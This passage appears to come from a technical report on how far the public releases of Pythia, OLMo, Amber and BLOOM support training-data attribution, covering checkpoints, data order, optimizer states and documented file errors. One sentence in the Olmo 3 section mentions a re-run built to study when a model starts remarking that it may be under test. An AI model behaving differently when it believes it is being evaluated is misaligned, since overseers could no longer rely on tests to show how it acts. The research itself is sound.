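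Some developers have designed their software to avoid this. Zhou and colleagues cite PaLM, a large Google language model whose training could resume from any checkpoint with bitwise-identical results, and note that few training systems achieve this. Stanford CRFM's *Levanter* (2023) claimed that the same code and data would give exactly the same result, even if the run lost its machines and restarted. The library's current documentation makes this claim for TPUs, Google's AI chips, and its design notes add that the hardware must be the same. These are the developers' own claims, which outsiders could test by replaying the steps between two released checkpoints.

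### Which analyses need identical numbers

Exact replay with metagradients must reproduce the original run's numerical values exactly, as must computing In-Run Data Shapley scores after training. Unrolled attribution over a window needs the same data order but can usually tolerate small numerical differences, because it starts from a saved state and runs for a limited number of steps. Retraining from a checkpoint with data removed also works without identical values, provided the effect of the removal is larger than the difference between two control runs.

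Frequent full-state checkpoints could limit numerical drift when a run can't be repeated exactly. A researcher could replay each interval from its own checkpoint and pass Δ, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards, from each interval to the one before it. Drift would then build up over one interval at most. The distance between the replayed weights and the next released checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the interval, would indicate how much drift remained.

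It is unclear how far a re-run can drift from the original before attribution scores become unreliable. Block rankings failed to carry over between runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer, but runs that differ only in rounding may agree much better, particularly late in training. A researcher could test this by scoring the same blocks in two re-runs with identical data and settings on different GPUs.

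## What Pythia released

EleutherAI published most of the Pythia training records that attribution needs: checkpoints, the training text in order, configuration files and, more recently, optimizer states for some models. But some of the files are faulty, and one public attempt to repeat a Pythia run did not reproduce its weights.

The main suite has models of eight sizes. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, its large collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated copy with repeated documents removed. In November 2023 it added models of 14 and 31 million parameters.

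### Checkpoints

EleutherAI hosts the Pythia models on Hugging Face. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved on the schedule given on the *Pythia-70M* page: step 0, each power of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of 299,892,736,000 tokens over the full run.

These checkpoints contain only weights. They are close together at the start, when the weights change fastest, but after step 1,000 more than a million sequences enter training between consecutive checkpoints. A gradient computed at the first checkpoint after a sequence's training step then uses weights from about 500 steps later, on average.

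For *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the 160-million-parameter model, saving checkpoints every 50 steps from step 100 to 3,000 and every 200 steps from there to 10,000. The retrained model's loss on held-out text differed from that of EleutherAI's model by 0.287 at step 1,000, but by no more than 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. Because this was a separate run with its own seed, its checkpoints cannot be used to determine which sequences shaped the released model.

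The first two checkpoints may hold the same weights. A user reported this for all Pythia models, according to the issue titles in *EleutherAI/pythia issues and pull requests*, a listing by the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms. A learning-rate warmup that starts at zero would explain it, because the first batch would update Adam's moments but not the weights.

### Data order

For each version of the Pile, Biderman and colleagues deliberately trained all model sizes on the same sequences at the same steps. Once someone finds the step at which a sequence was used, they can therefore use that step for every size trained on that version.

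Pythia's README explains how to recover the order of the training data. In the copy that Ecosyste.ms made in March 2025, EleutherAI offers the tokenized text in two files, along with a script that rebuilds the data loader and a tool that extracts the batches for any range of steps. It advises against tokenizing the Pile again, since that might change the order. Hugging Face also has a repackaged copy of the deduplicated Pile that labels each sequence with its batch number.

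GPT-NeoX, the library EleutherAI used for training, builds the order of its training data from three arrays, which set the order of the documents, the place where each sequence starts, and the shuffling of the sequences. In March 2024 a user asked for these arrays in issue 153 of EleutherAI's *Issues*, the project's public issue tracker, and the request was still open without a reply late that year. EleutherAI now publishes such arrays for ten seeds in *Pile Preshuffled Seeds*, a 32.1 GB dataset. The file names indicate a total of 147,164,160 sequences, 0.5% more than the 146,432,000 that one run used.

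EleutherAI gives conflicting instructions about which text these arrays describe. The dataset's page tells users to combine them with the preshuffled Pile, a tokenized copy that EleutherAI had already put in random order. The page for one of the extra training runs, *pythia-160m-seed1*, tells them to tokenize the Pile themselves. The file sizes support the second instruction. The document array takes up 842 MB, enough for about 210 million documents at four bytes each, but the preshuffled Pile is one continuous stream with no document boundaries, according to the blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*. The missing boundaries also make it harder to trace a sequence's score back to a document.

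The Pile's original text is harder to obtain than the tokenized version. EleutherAI's *pile* repository contains a description and a loading script but no data, and the model pages send readers to the Pile's website or a community mirror. The tokenized text is in EleutherAI's *pile-standard-pythia-preshuffled*, in files of 30 GB each. *Readout recipe-control models (31M, 4 matched arms)* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists this dataset among its data sources, which suggests that people could still download it this year.

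The deduplicated models were trained on a version of the Pile with 207 billion tokens, so a run of 300 billion tokens goes through it about one and a half times. Nearly half of the sequences therefore enter training twice, and attribution has to count their effects at both steps. The same list of issues includes an open question about how to identify the repeats.

### Optimizer states

For a long time, EleutherAI did not publish most of the optimizer states. According to the README as of March 2025, it offered full GPT-NeoX checkpoints only for the final step of the deduplicated models, and anyone who wanted other steps had to request them by email. EleutherAI cited the size of the files and the low demand it expected.

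The 1-billion-parameter model now has a fuller release, EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, which includes the weights, Adam's moments and the training configuration for all 154 checkpoints. Its description does not mention the learning-rate scheduler or the random-number state. *Pythia Paths*, an unofficial note on the suite, reports finding both in a sample of GPT-NeoX checkpoints and links to step 1,000 of the 70-million-parameter model as an example. It also warns that coverage is inconsistent between model sizes.

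Missing scheduler or random-number state would matter little, because the step number and configuration file supply the learning rate and the position in the data, and only dropout would need the random-number state. Training in fp16 is a bigger concern. All the models except the 1-billion one used this 16-bit number format, which has a narrow range. Programs that train in fp16 usually multiply the loss by a scale factor that changes during training, and skip an update when the gradients overflow. A skipped batch has no influence on the model, so a re-run has to restore the scale factor and skip the same batches.

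| Models | Weights | Public optimizer states | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, 31M | 154 steps | None listed on their pages | Standard and deduplicated models changed names in 2026 |
| 70M | 154 steps | Step 1,000 at least; final step for the deduplicated model | |
| 160M, 410M, 1.4B | 154 steps | Final step for the deduplicated models | Older versions have different step labels |
| 1B | 154 steps | All 154 steps | |
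| 2.8B standard | Corrupt | Corrupt | EleutherAI is repairing the files |
| 2.8B deduplicated | 154 steps | Final step at least | Probably trained on the standard Pile |
| 6.9B, 12B | 154 steps | Final step for the deduplicated models | Different initialization from the smaller models |

### An attempt to repeat the training

*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* tests whether EleutherAI trained the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model on the wrong text. It loads the step-0 checkpoint, continues training on each version of the Pile with the original software, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the released ones.

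None of the runs matched the released weights exactly. The biggest factor was gradient accumulation, in which a GPU splits its share of a batch into pieces and adds up their gradients before the update. The original run used 64 GPUs and no accumulation. On the standard Pile, the distance from the released weights was 3.75 with 32 pieces per update, 2.72 with 16 and 2.36 with 8. Changing the type of GPU, the attention routine or the library versions made almost no difference.

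The standard Pile came closer than the deduplicated one in every comparison, even though the model's name includes "deduped". The control was the same test on the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model, which EleutherAI probably did train on the deduplicated Pile.

| Step | Distance after training on the deduplicated Pile | Distance after training on the standard Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
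| 32 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 3.89 | 5.06 |
| 512 | 38.11 | 42.33 |
| 1,000 | 113.34 | 121.67 |

Here the deduplicated text came closer, so the method can apparently distinguish the two versions. The author calls the evidence on the 2.8-billion-parameter model convincing but not conclusive, which seems fair because the experiment is unreviewed and the margins are small.

The control casts doubt on exact replay, because by step 1,000 the run on the right text was almost as far from the released weights as the run on the wrong text. Rounding alone may explain this, since early training magnifies small differences. The re-run may also have used the right text in the wrong order. The 70-million-parameter model was also trained on the preshuffled Pile with and without GPT-NeoX's own shuffling of sequences, and the distances from the released weights at step 128 were 3.89 and 3.93. If one of those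 orders was the original, its run should have been noticeably closer, unless rounding had already hidden the difference.

The optimizer states of the 1-billion model could settle the question for that model. Adam's first moment starts at zero, so after one step it is the first batch's gradient times 1 − β₁, apart from any clipping. A researcher could compute the gradient of a candidate first batch at the step-0 weights and compare its direction with that of the saved moment from step 1. The two should match almost perfectly if the batch is right. Later batches could be checked against public loss curves, which the README links to for seven models, including the 1-billion model and both 2.8-billion models. EleutherAI calls the collection messy and says the match between models and logs is partial.

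### Versions and names that mislead

EleutherAI retrained the suite in 2023 to fix inconsistencies between runs and kept the old models under names ending in "v0". The old models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters used batches of 4 million tokens and ran for 71,500 steps. EleutherAI doubled their step labels so that checkpoints with the same label were trained on the same number of tokens. For these models, the v0 checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is actually from step 500. SOURCE multiplies the learning rate by the number of steps in each segment, so using these checkpoints' labels as step counts doubles that product.

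In v0, the learning rate for the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models fell to zero by the end of training, while the rate for the smaller models stopped at a tenth of its peak, according to the list of changes in EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*. The last sequences in a v0 12-billion run therefore had almost no effect on the weights, however large their gradients were. In the current suite, the rate stops at a tenth of its peak for all models.

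The current 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models started from a different kind of random initialization than the smaller ones. According to *Pythia Paths*, their configuration files lacked one setting. EleutherAI's issue list includes an open report of inconsistent initialization for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which supports part of this account. Attribution within either model is unaffected if it starts from the released step-0 weights. Comparisons with the smaller models are less clean because initialization differs as well as size.

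Loading the step-0 weights also avoids an initialization error at the small end of the suite. In *Model init does not correspond to paper's (and pre-trained weights') initialization scheme*, a comment on the 70-million-parameter model's page, jacobpfau points out that Transformers, the usual library for running these models, creates new Pythia models with quite different random weights from the ones EleutherAI started with.

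Until February 27, 2026, the addresses for the smallest standard models, with 14 million and 31 million parameters, led to models that EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated Pile, according to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* and *Pythia-31M*. Those models have moved to new addresses ending in "deduped", but the page for the deduplicated 14-million-parameter model still states that no standard version exists. A researcher who downloaded either model before the change and now fetches the data order for the standard Pile would score sequences from the wrong run.

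The standard 2.8-billion-parameter model has the most serious fault. Its GPT-NeoX files contain the same weights at every step, and so do two of the three sets of files for ordinary use. In the third set, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint from the same step. A checkpoint-gradient sum over that set would run without an error but give scores for the deduplicated model. The v0 version of the standard model seems sound.

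### PolyPythias

*PolyPythias* adds nine seeds for each of the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These 45 extra runs use the standard Pile, and each has 154 weights-only checkpoints. Comparing them with the original models shows how much a model's answers vary when only the seed changes.

Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. If the model trained with seed 3 repeats a false claim and the one trained with seed 7 does not, the claim's source may have appeared at a more influential point in the first run, or the different initial weights may have changed how the models learned it.

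EleutherAI also trained six 160-million-parameter models to separate the effects of initial weights and data order. Three use the original initial weights with new data orders, and three use the original data order with new initial weights. Three runs of each kind at a single model size give only a rough idea of how much each factor contributes.

The old naming error also affects the smallest models. *Pythia Paths* reports that the published evaluations of the original 14- and 31-million-parameter models used the versions trained on the deduplicated Pile, while the nine extra seeds were trained on the standard Pile. Comparisons between the original run and the extra seeds therefore varied both the training data and the seed. EleutherAI's corrections on the model pages are consistent with this account. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing the extra seeds only with each other or with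 the corrected models.

### Which analyses Pythia supports

Checkpoint-gradient sums and SOURCE both work for every model size with sound weights, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. With the data order, a researcher can limit attribution to the first checkpoint after a sequence entered training or, in a deduplicated run, the first after each of its two appearances. For the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model, it would be wise to check first which version of the Pile matches the logged losses.

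Researchers can compute optimizer-aware scores at any of the 154 checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. For the other deduplicated models, they can do so only at the end of training, unless they estimate the second moment at an earlier checkpoint from the preceding batches. Scores at the end of training show which text would have pushed the finished model towards or away from an answer, but not what a sequence did when it entered the run 100,000 steps earlier.

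Unrolled attribution over a window is most practical on the 1-billion-parameter model, which has a starting state every 1,000 steps. A window of 100 steps needs 102,400 sequences from the tokenized files. At the other sizes, the surest place to try it is the start of training, which needs no saved optimizer state. The re-run can be compared there with Pythia's checkpoints at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. Most later windows are not possible at these sizes because the optimizer states are missing.

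No one has demonstrated exact replay at any model size. The obvious first test is to replay the 1-billion model from step 1 to step 2, because the public checkpoints include the full state at both steps. After that, the gaps between checkpoints double in length, and beyond step 1,000 the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Failure on the single step would rule out exact replay on the hardware and software used, though success would not guarantee exact replay over 1,000 steps.

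Retraining from a checkpoint with altered data has worked, at least for the team that ran the original training. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues resumed training several models trained on deduplicated data, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the text for 7% of training, or about 10,000 steps. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried 21%, or about 30,000 steps. The summary in *Pythia Paths* reports that the targeted measures of bias fell, with little loss on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

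The released models continued from the same checkpoints on the unaltered text, so comparing against them gives good evidence that the pronouns caused the change. A control run restarted in the same way would have shown how much the restart itself contributed. The swap altered pronouns throughout about 21 billion tokens. Removing a single document would have a far smaller effect, which could easily be impossible to distinguish from the rounding differences between two runs.

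Outsiders can do the same kind of experiment with the 1-billion-parameter model, starting from any checkpoint saved before the documents of interest entered training. Most other models have public optimizer states only for the final step, so a rerun from an earlier checkpoint would have to start with empty or estimated moments.

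## What OLMo released

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published the first OLMo models in 2024 with files that record the data order and, unlike most Pythia models, an optimizer state for every checkpoint. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are larger releases, but Ai2 trained those models in several stages. The released 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models are averages of several runs, so no single training trajectory leads to them.

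### OLMo 1: checkpoints and data order

The first generation consists of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 trillion, and a "Twin" of the 7-billion model trained on 2 trillion. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for a total of more than 500 per model, according to the launch post by Groeneveld and colleagues.

In the original training format, each checkpoint is a folder with separate files for the settings at that step, the weights, the optimizer state and the trainer's state. Ai2's training script can resume from a folder's web address. Outsiders cannot browse these folders, so they have to look up the addresses in Ai2's tables in the OLMo repository and request each file by name.

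Ai2 also published a shuffle index for each pass through the data, which lists sequence numbers in the order the run used them, at four bytes each. To find the batch for step t with batch size b, a researcher reads entries t·b to (t+1)·b − 1 and fetches those sequences from the token files named in the configuration. The repository's README includes a short program that does this. Searching the index for a sequence number gives the step at which that sequence entered training.

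The sequence numbers count through the token files in the order the configuration lists them. Users have to edit that list to point to their own copies, and the lookup returns the wrong text if they change the order. The README's fine-tuning instructions tell users to reset the trainer's state, but a replay has to keep it, because a reset run starts counting steps and data from zero.

### Conflicting settings in the OLMo 1 documentation

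A comment in the README's program describes a batch as 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the usual figure for OLMo, but Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B* gives 2,160 sequences for the 7-billion-parameter model. The checkpoint names support 2,160. One lists 452,000 steps and 2,000 billion tokens, which matches 2,160 sequences per step, while 2,048 would give only 1,896 billion tokens.

The difference is small for one step but grows over the run. Sequence 300,000,000 in the shuffle index entered training at step 138,888 if batches held 2,160 sequences, but at step 146,484 if they held 2,048. By step 452,000, someone using the wrong batch size would fetch text that the run had used about 23,000 steps earlier.

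The card also gives two values of β₂ for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.99 in one table and 0.95 in another. Rebuilding the second moment would take about 460 recorded batches at 0.99 and 100 at 0.95. The settings file in each checkpoint folder is a more reliable source than the card for both the batch size and β₂, because it describes the run at that step.

The card also lists Adam's ε as 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the common default of 10⁻⁸. Gradient clipping limited each gradient to a length of 1, so a typical entry across the 7 billion weights is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. That makes ε about as large as √v̂ for a typical weight. If one weight has √v̂ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and another has 10⁻⁴, Adam with OLMo's ε scales up the first weight's gradient 9 times as much as the second's. An optimizer-aware score that used the default ε would put the ratio at 50 and give far too much importance to weights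 with tiny gradients.

The learning-rate schedule also needs a correction at the end. The planned schedule fell linearly to a tenth of the peak, but the card distinguishes the released model from a checkpoint at step 556,000 whose learning rate was "not annealed to 0", so the released model trained further while the rate fell to zero. Applying the published minimum rate to those last steps would overstate the effect of every sequence in them.

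### Missing and restored files

A few of the 7-billion model's Hugging Face checkpoints were "lost due to an error", according to the same card. The loss of training files was larger. In February 2025, a user wrote in issue 796 of the OLMo repository that they could not find the optimizer and trainer states. Ai2 staff replied that they had deleted the files by mistake and begun restoring them. It is unclear whether they recovered every step, so a project that depends on a particular optimizer state should start by downloading it.

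Such a loss is less serious because the data order is published, and it is easier to make up for than a missing weight file. Someone with the weights from one step and the 460 batches before it could estimate the second moment as described earlier. Those batches contain about 2 billion tokens, which the 224 GPUs that trained Amber would process in about an hour.

The training checkpoints can be converted to the standard Hugging Face format. When mwhanna asked in *Intermediate Checkpoints* for intermediate versions of the 1-billion-parameter model in that format, staff pointed to a conversion script that takes 5 to 10 minutes per checkpoint, and later uploaded the converted files themselves. The data depends on one main host. In *Unable to download dataset (either thru datasets or wget)*, devingulliver reported that the host appeared to be down, although the problem later went away.

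### The Twin and the April 2024 model

Ai2 trained the Twin on AMD GPUs at LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and the main 7-billion-parameter model on NVIDIA GPUs. Comparing the two at 2 trillion tokens shows how similar separate runs can become, but the Twin's checkpoints cannot be used to compute attribution scores for the main model.

In April 2024, Ai2 released an updated 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.05 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096. The public log for its last phase, Ai2's *OLMo 1.7 7B anneal*, shows that the run started from step 477,000 and covered 50 billion tokens. The run's name includes "resume_optimizer", which suggests that it kept Adam's moments from the previous phase. The log gives the starting checkpoint only as a path in Ai2's storage, so an outsider must match it to a public file by step number.

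### OLMo 2: two stages and several endings

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes training in two stages. Stage 1 uses 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. Stage 2, which the paper calls mid-training, uses a smaller mix of higher-quality web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia text, instructions and synthetic mathematics, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Ai2 ran stage 2 several times for each model, starting from the same stage 1 checkpoint with the data in a different random order each time.

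| | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 steps | 1,907,359 | 928,646 | 596,057 |
| Stage 1 tokens | 4.0 trillion | 3.9 trillion | 5.0 trillion |
| Tokens per step | 2.1 million | 4.2 million | 8.4 million |
| Stage 2 runs | 3 of 50 billion tokens | 3 of 50 billion tokens | 3 of 100 billion and 1 of 300 billion tokens |
| Released model | The run with seed 42 | Average of all 3 | Average of all 4 |

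Some text entered training more than once. The 13-billion-parameter model passed through the 3.9-trillion-token mix about 1.3 times, so more than a quarter of its stage 1 sequences appeared twice. Both stages draw on the same 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and Wikibooks and the same 58.6 billion tokens of academic papers. A Wikipedia article could therefore have influenced the 7-billion-parameter model once in stage 1 and again in each of the three stage 2 runs.

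Ai2 stopped stage 1 of the 7-billion-parameter model at about 3.9 trillion tokens, although the learning rate followed a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion. The rate at that point was about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the peak. Someone who assumed that the schedule ended where stage 1 did would calculate 3 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value.

OLMo 2 also added z-loss to its training loss, with a weight of 10⁻⁵. This small penalty keeps the model's raw output scores from growing, and the gradient of a training example in the attribution formula has to include it. The first OLMo applied weight decay to the embeddings, the weights that represent individual tokens, but OLMo 2 did not, so the two generations need different weight-decay settings.

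### What the OLMo 2 files contain

As of June 2026, the OLMo repository is no longer active, but its README still links to the OLMo 2 checkpoints, configurations and public logs. Groeneveld and colleagues write there that checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps, in both a training format and the Hugging Face format.

The Hugging Face files are weights-only. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-7B* lists weights, a model configuration and tokenizer files. The weights are split into six parts, the first of which is 4.95 GB. Six parts of that size would come to about four bytes per weight, so the main release appears to store weights in 32-bit precision.

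The training format can hold everything a restart needs. Ai2's *Source code for olmo_core.train.checkpoint* shows that the library saves the weights, the optimizer state, and the trainer's state, which has one file per process. The trainer's state is the natural place for the data position and the random-number state. If a run resumes with more processes than it started with, the extra processes load the first process's file, so any random-number state would not carry over exactly.

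The loader also accepts folders without the trainer's state, so a checkpoint in the training format may not be full-state. Researchers should check for both parts before planning a replay. Those who need only v for an optimizer-aware score can use an OLMo-core function that loads chosen entries without the rest of the checkpoint.

The OLMo 2 README provides configurations and seeds for the data order instead of the shuffle indexes that came with OLMo 1. An outsider has to recompute the order with Ai2's loader and check it against the losses in the public log. The configurations read tokenized data directly from Ai2's server, which avoids the risks of tokenizing the text again. Ai2 also distributes the stage 1 text as individual documents in *OLMo mix 1124*. Each document has an identifier and a provenance field, which helps trace a passage back to its source.

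The checkpoint names need care:

- Some early checkpoints of the 7-billion model lack the "stage1" prefix, as Neelectric, in *Stage clarifications*, pointed out. They include irregular steps such as 150, 600 and 850, and a program that selects names by prefix would miss them.
- The 13-billion model's published checkpoints start later than the 7-billion model's, according to a question on its model page, so fewer early weights are available.
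- The stage 2 run numbers do not refer to the same seeds across models. Run 1 used seed 42 for the 7-billion model but seed 42069 for the 1-billion model.
- The README labels the 13-billion model's 300-billion-token run with step 11,931, the same as the 100-billion-token runs. At 8.4 million tokens a step, 300 billion tokens would take about 35,800 steps, so the label is probably a copying error.

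### Attribution for an averaged model

The final 7- and 13-billion-parameter models are plain averages of the weights at the end of each stage 2 run, a procedure that Ai2 calls "souping". The average is not a state that any run passed through, so the leave-one-out formula does not apply to it directly. A first-order version is easy to derive. If N runs end at weights θ¹ to θᴺ, and dropping an example z would shift run n's final weights by Δθⁿ, then

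```
θ̄ = (θ¹ + … + θᴺ) / N
shift in θ̄ = (Δθ¹ + … + Δθᴺ) / N
effect of z on q ≈ ∇ℓ(θ̄, q)ᵀ · (Δθ¹ + … + Δθᴺ) / N
```

An example's effect is therefore the average of its effects through each run, with the test gradient taken at the averaged weights. A stage 1 example changes the starting point that all the stage 2 runs share, and each run carries that change forward through its own batches. When a stage 2 example appears in every run, the formula averages over its positions in those runs. If an example appears in only one of the 13-billion model's four runs, it shifts the final weights by a quarter as much as it shifts that run's weights.

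In the one-weight model, suppose stage 1 trains on the example 4 at a learning rate of 0.5, which moves θ from 0 to 2. Two stage 2 runs then train on the examples 0 and 2 in opposite orders.

| | Final θ | Final θ without the 0 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run with order 0, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Run with order 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |

For a test item at 3, the gradient at the averaged weight is −1.75, so the estimated effect of dropping the 0 is −1.75 × 0.75 = −1.31. The true effect is −1.03, and the difference is first-order error. A shortcut is to score the example in each run with that run's final gradient and average the two scores, which gives −1.38. The two estimates are close here because the gradient changes linearly with θ. In a real network, the gradient at the averaged weights can differ more from the runs' final gradients.

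Metagradient methods need only a small change. Each stage 2 run gets its own backward sweep, starting with Δ equal to 1/N times the test gradient at θ̄. When the sweeps reach the shared stage 1 checkpoint, the researcher adds their Δ values and continues with a single sweep through stage 1. For the 7-billion model, this means three sweeps of 11,931 steps before reaching stage 1. Even those sweeps are probably too long to be reliable, since MAGIC predicted retraining poorly over windows of a few hundred steps.

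Averaging the three runs also makes an example's position in stage 2 matter less. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over 11,931 steps, so a sequence used at step 1,000 of one run, 6,000 of another and 11,000 of the third receives 92%, 50% and 8% of the starting rate. Its influence on the averaged model is about half what it would be at the full rate, whereas in a single run it could have had almost none just because it came last. The released model is therefore closer than a single run would be to the average over data orders that SOURCE estimates, at least for stage 2.

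The final averaged weights, θ̄, have no optimizer state. An optimizer-aware score at θ̄ would have to use moments from the separate runs, and no training update used those moments with θ̄.

The 1-billion-parameter model avoids these complications because Ai2 released the last checkpoint of the seed 42 run. The other two runs are useful controls because all three started from the same weights and trained on the same amount of the stage 2 mix, in different orders. If the seed 42 model repeats a false claim that the other two do not, its data order during the last 50 billion tokens is probably the cause, although rounding could also have contributed.

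### The early-training re-run of the 1-billion model

After training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, Ai2 went back to the official step 0 weights and trained again for 37,000 steps, about 2% of stage 1, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Ai2's *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* says that the new checkpoints "aren't identical to the original run" because LLM training environments are not deterministic, and that performance may differ slightly.

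The suggested steps for comparing the two runs are 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, the checkpoints that exist in both repositories. The official Hugging Face repository therefore lacks most of the early checkpoints, despite the promise in the README of one at least every 1,000 steps.

The re-run's checkpoints cannot fill those gaps for attribution because they belong to a separate run. Comparing the two runs could still help show how much drift attribution can tolerate. A researcher could score the same sequences at step 10,000 of both runs and compare the rankings. If the rankings agree closely, ordinary rounding differences do little harm to checkpoint-gradient scores, even early in training. If they disagree, scores from any inexact replay are suspect. The test requires no training, only gradients at two public checkpoints.

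### Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in 7- and 32-billion-parameter sizes. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* quotes Ai2's statement that the release includes "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency" used to build the models. The recipe has more stages than before. Pretraining and mid-training are followed by a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle, then by post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

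For the 7-billion-parameter base model, checkpoint names begin with "stage1" for pretraining, "stage2" for mid-training and "stage3" for long-context training, according to a copy of the model's documentation hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers. These names make it easy to place SOURCE's segment boundaries where the data changed. As with OLMo 2, the files published for running the model do not contain Adam's moments, so a release of "every checkpoint" supports optimizer-aware scores and unrolled attribution only where the training-format files are also public.

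*OLMo-3-32B SFT*, by cbai-eval-awareness, uses the released post-training artifacts to repeat the first 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The group used Ai2's library and pre-tokenized data in what it calls "faithful data order". It published weights at steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 to study when the model starts to mention that it may be undergoing a test. The data and recipe are therefore usable, but the page reports no comparison with Ai2's own weights, so it is unclear whether the re-run followed the same path. MAGIC worked well over 100 steps, which makes this stage a promising place to test it.

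Later post-training stages need different records. Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of answers, one labeled as better, so the pairs and their order are enough. Reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it writes during the run, so a replay would need the prompts and the sampled answers and rewards from every step. Deleting a prompt would also change the later answers, which is the problem Rege identified.

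### OlmoTrace

Ai2 also offers OlmoTrace, which finds passages in the training data that match parts of an OLMo model's response word for word. It searches an index of the text and uses no gradients, checkpoints or optimizer states, so it is fast enough for everyday use and works equally well for an averaged model.

A match does not show that the document caused the response. The same sentence may appear in thousands of documents, so deleting any one would change nothing, and a model can also learn a claim from documents that phrase it differently. Gradient scores can disagree with exact matching, as in Wang and colleagues' GPT-2 test. OlmoTrace can still save work for gradient methods. Scoring 4 trillion tokens is impractical, but a researcher could start with the matching documents, find the steps that used them and compute scores for those sequences only. This search would miss influential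 documents that share no wording with the response.

### Which analyses each generation supports

| Analysis | OLMo 1 | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B and 13B | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint-gradient sums | Yes | Yes, with few early Hugging Face checkpoints | Yes, averaged over the stage 2 runs | Yes |
| Optimizer-aware scores at a checkpoint | Where the optimizer files are available | With training-format checkpoints | With training-format checkpoints of single runs, not at the final average | With training-format checkpoints, if public |
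| Unrolled attribution over a window | Yes, from a full-state checkpoint | Yes, after recomputing the data order | Within a single run | As for OLMo 2 1B |
| Exact replay with metagradients | Not demonstrated | Ai2's own re-run from step 0 differed | Not demonstrated; needs every stage 2 run | Not demonstrated |
| Retraining with data removed | From an available full-state checkpoint | One stage 2 run of 50 billion tokens | Every stage 2 run | From a full-state checkpoint, if public |

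Checkpoint-gradient sums are simplest to compute for OLMo 1, because its shuffle index can be used to find the first checkpoint after each sequence was used in training. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, as in most of Pythia's training, but the 7-billion-parameter model has about 500 intervals between checkpoints, and most of them come after the early phase when the model changes quickly. For most sequences, the delay between the training step and the next checkpoint therefore matters less than it does in Pythia's interval from step 1,000 to step 2,000.

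OLMo 1 is also the release that best supports unrolled attribution over a window, provided the optimizer files are available. A researcher can start a window at any checkpoint, and the batches that follow are listed in order. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a 100-step window covers 216,000 sequences, or about 440 million tokens. Full-state checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a researcher who re-runs a whole interval can measure how far the result drifted from the next checkpoint.

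Exact replay looks least likely for OLMo 2 1B because Ai2 failed to repeat the early steps exactly. Replay may still be possible from a later checkpoint, or on the original hardware with deterministic settings. For OLMo 1, the obvious test is to resume the 7-billion-parameter model from one full-state checkpoint, train for 1,000 steps, and compare the weights with those in the next checkpoint.

Retraining with data removed is most practical in stage 2 of OLMo 2. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it requires a run of 50 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the tokens in stage 1, plus a control run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the three runs total 150 billion tokens, which would take about three days at the speed of Amber's training, and the control requires the same amount of training again. The removed documents must not have appeared in stage 1, which is true of much of the synthetic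 mathematics but not of Wikipedia.

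## What Amber and BLOOM released

LLM360 published all of Amber's training text, divided into the 360 chunks used during training, but did not save any optimizer states. BigScience published BLOOM's full training state at the last step, but can distribute only part of its training text.

In the LLM360 paper, Liu and colleagues compared sixteen language models on seven kinds of artifact, including optimizer states, a reproducible data order and the data itself. They ticked all seven for both Amber and BLOOM, so their checklist shows neither gap, but the files and the developers' own notes support fewer ticks.

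| | Amber, 6.7 billion parameters | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 360 checkpoints, about 762 steps apart | 21 checkpoints, mostly 5,000 steps apart, and the final one at step 95,000 |
| Initial weights | Apparently missing | Not listed |
| Optimizer state | None | Step 95,000 only |
| Training text | All of it, as tokens | 223 of 498 components |
| Data order | Known by chunk | Not recoverable from the public text |
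| Learning rate | Schedule in the paper, public log | Schedule in the paper, public log |

### Amber's checkpoints

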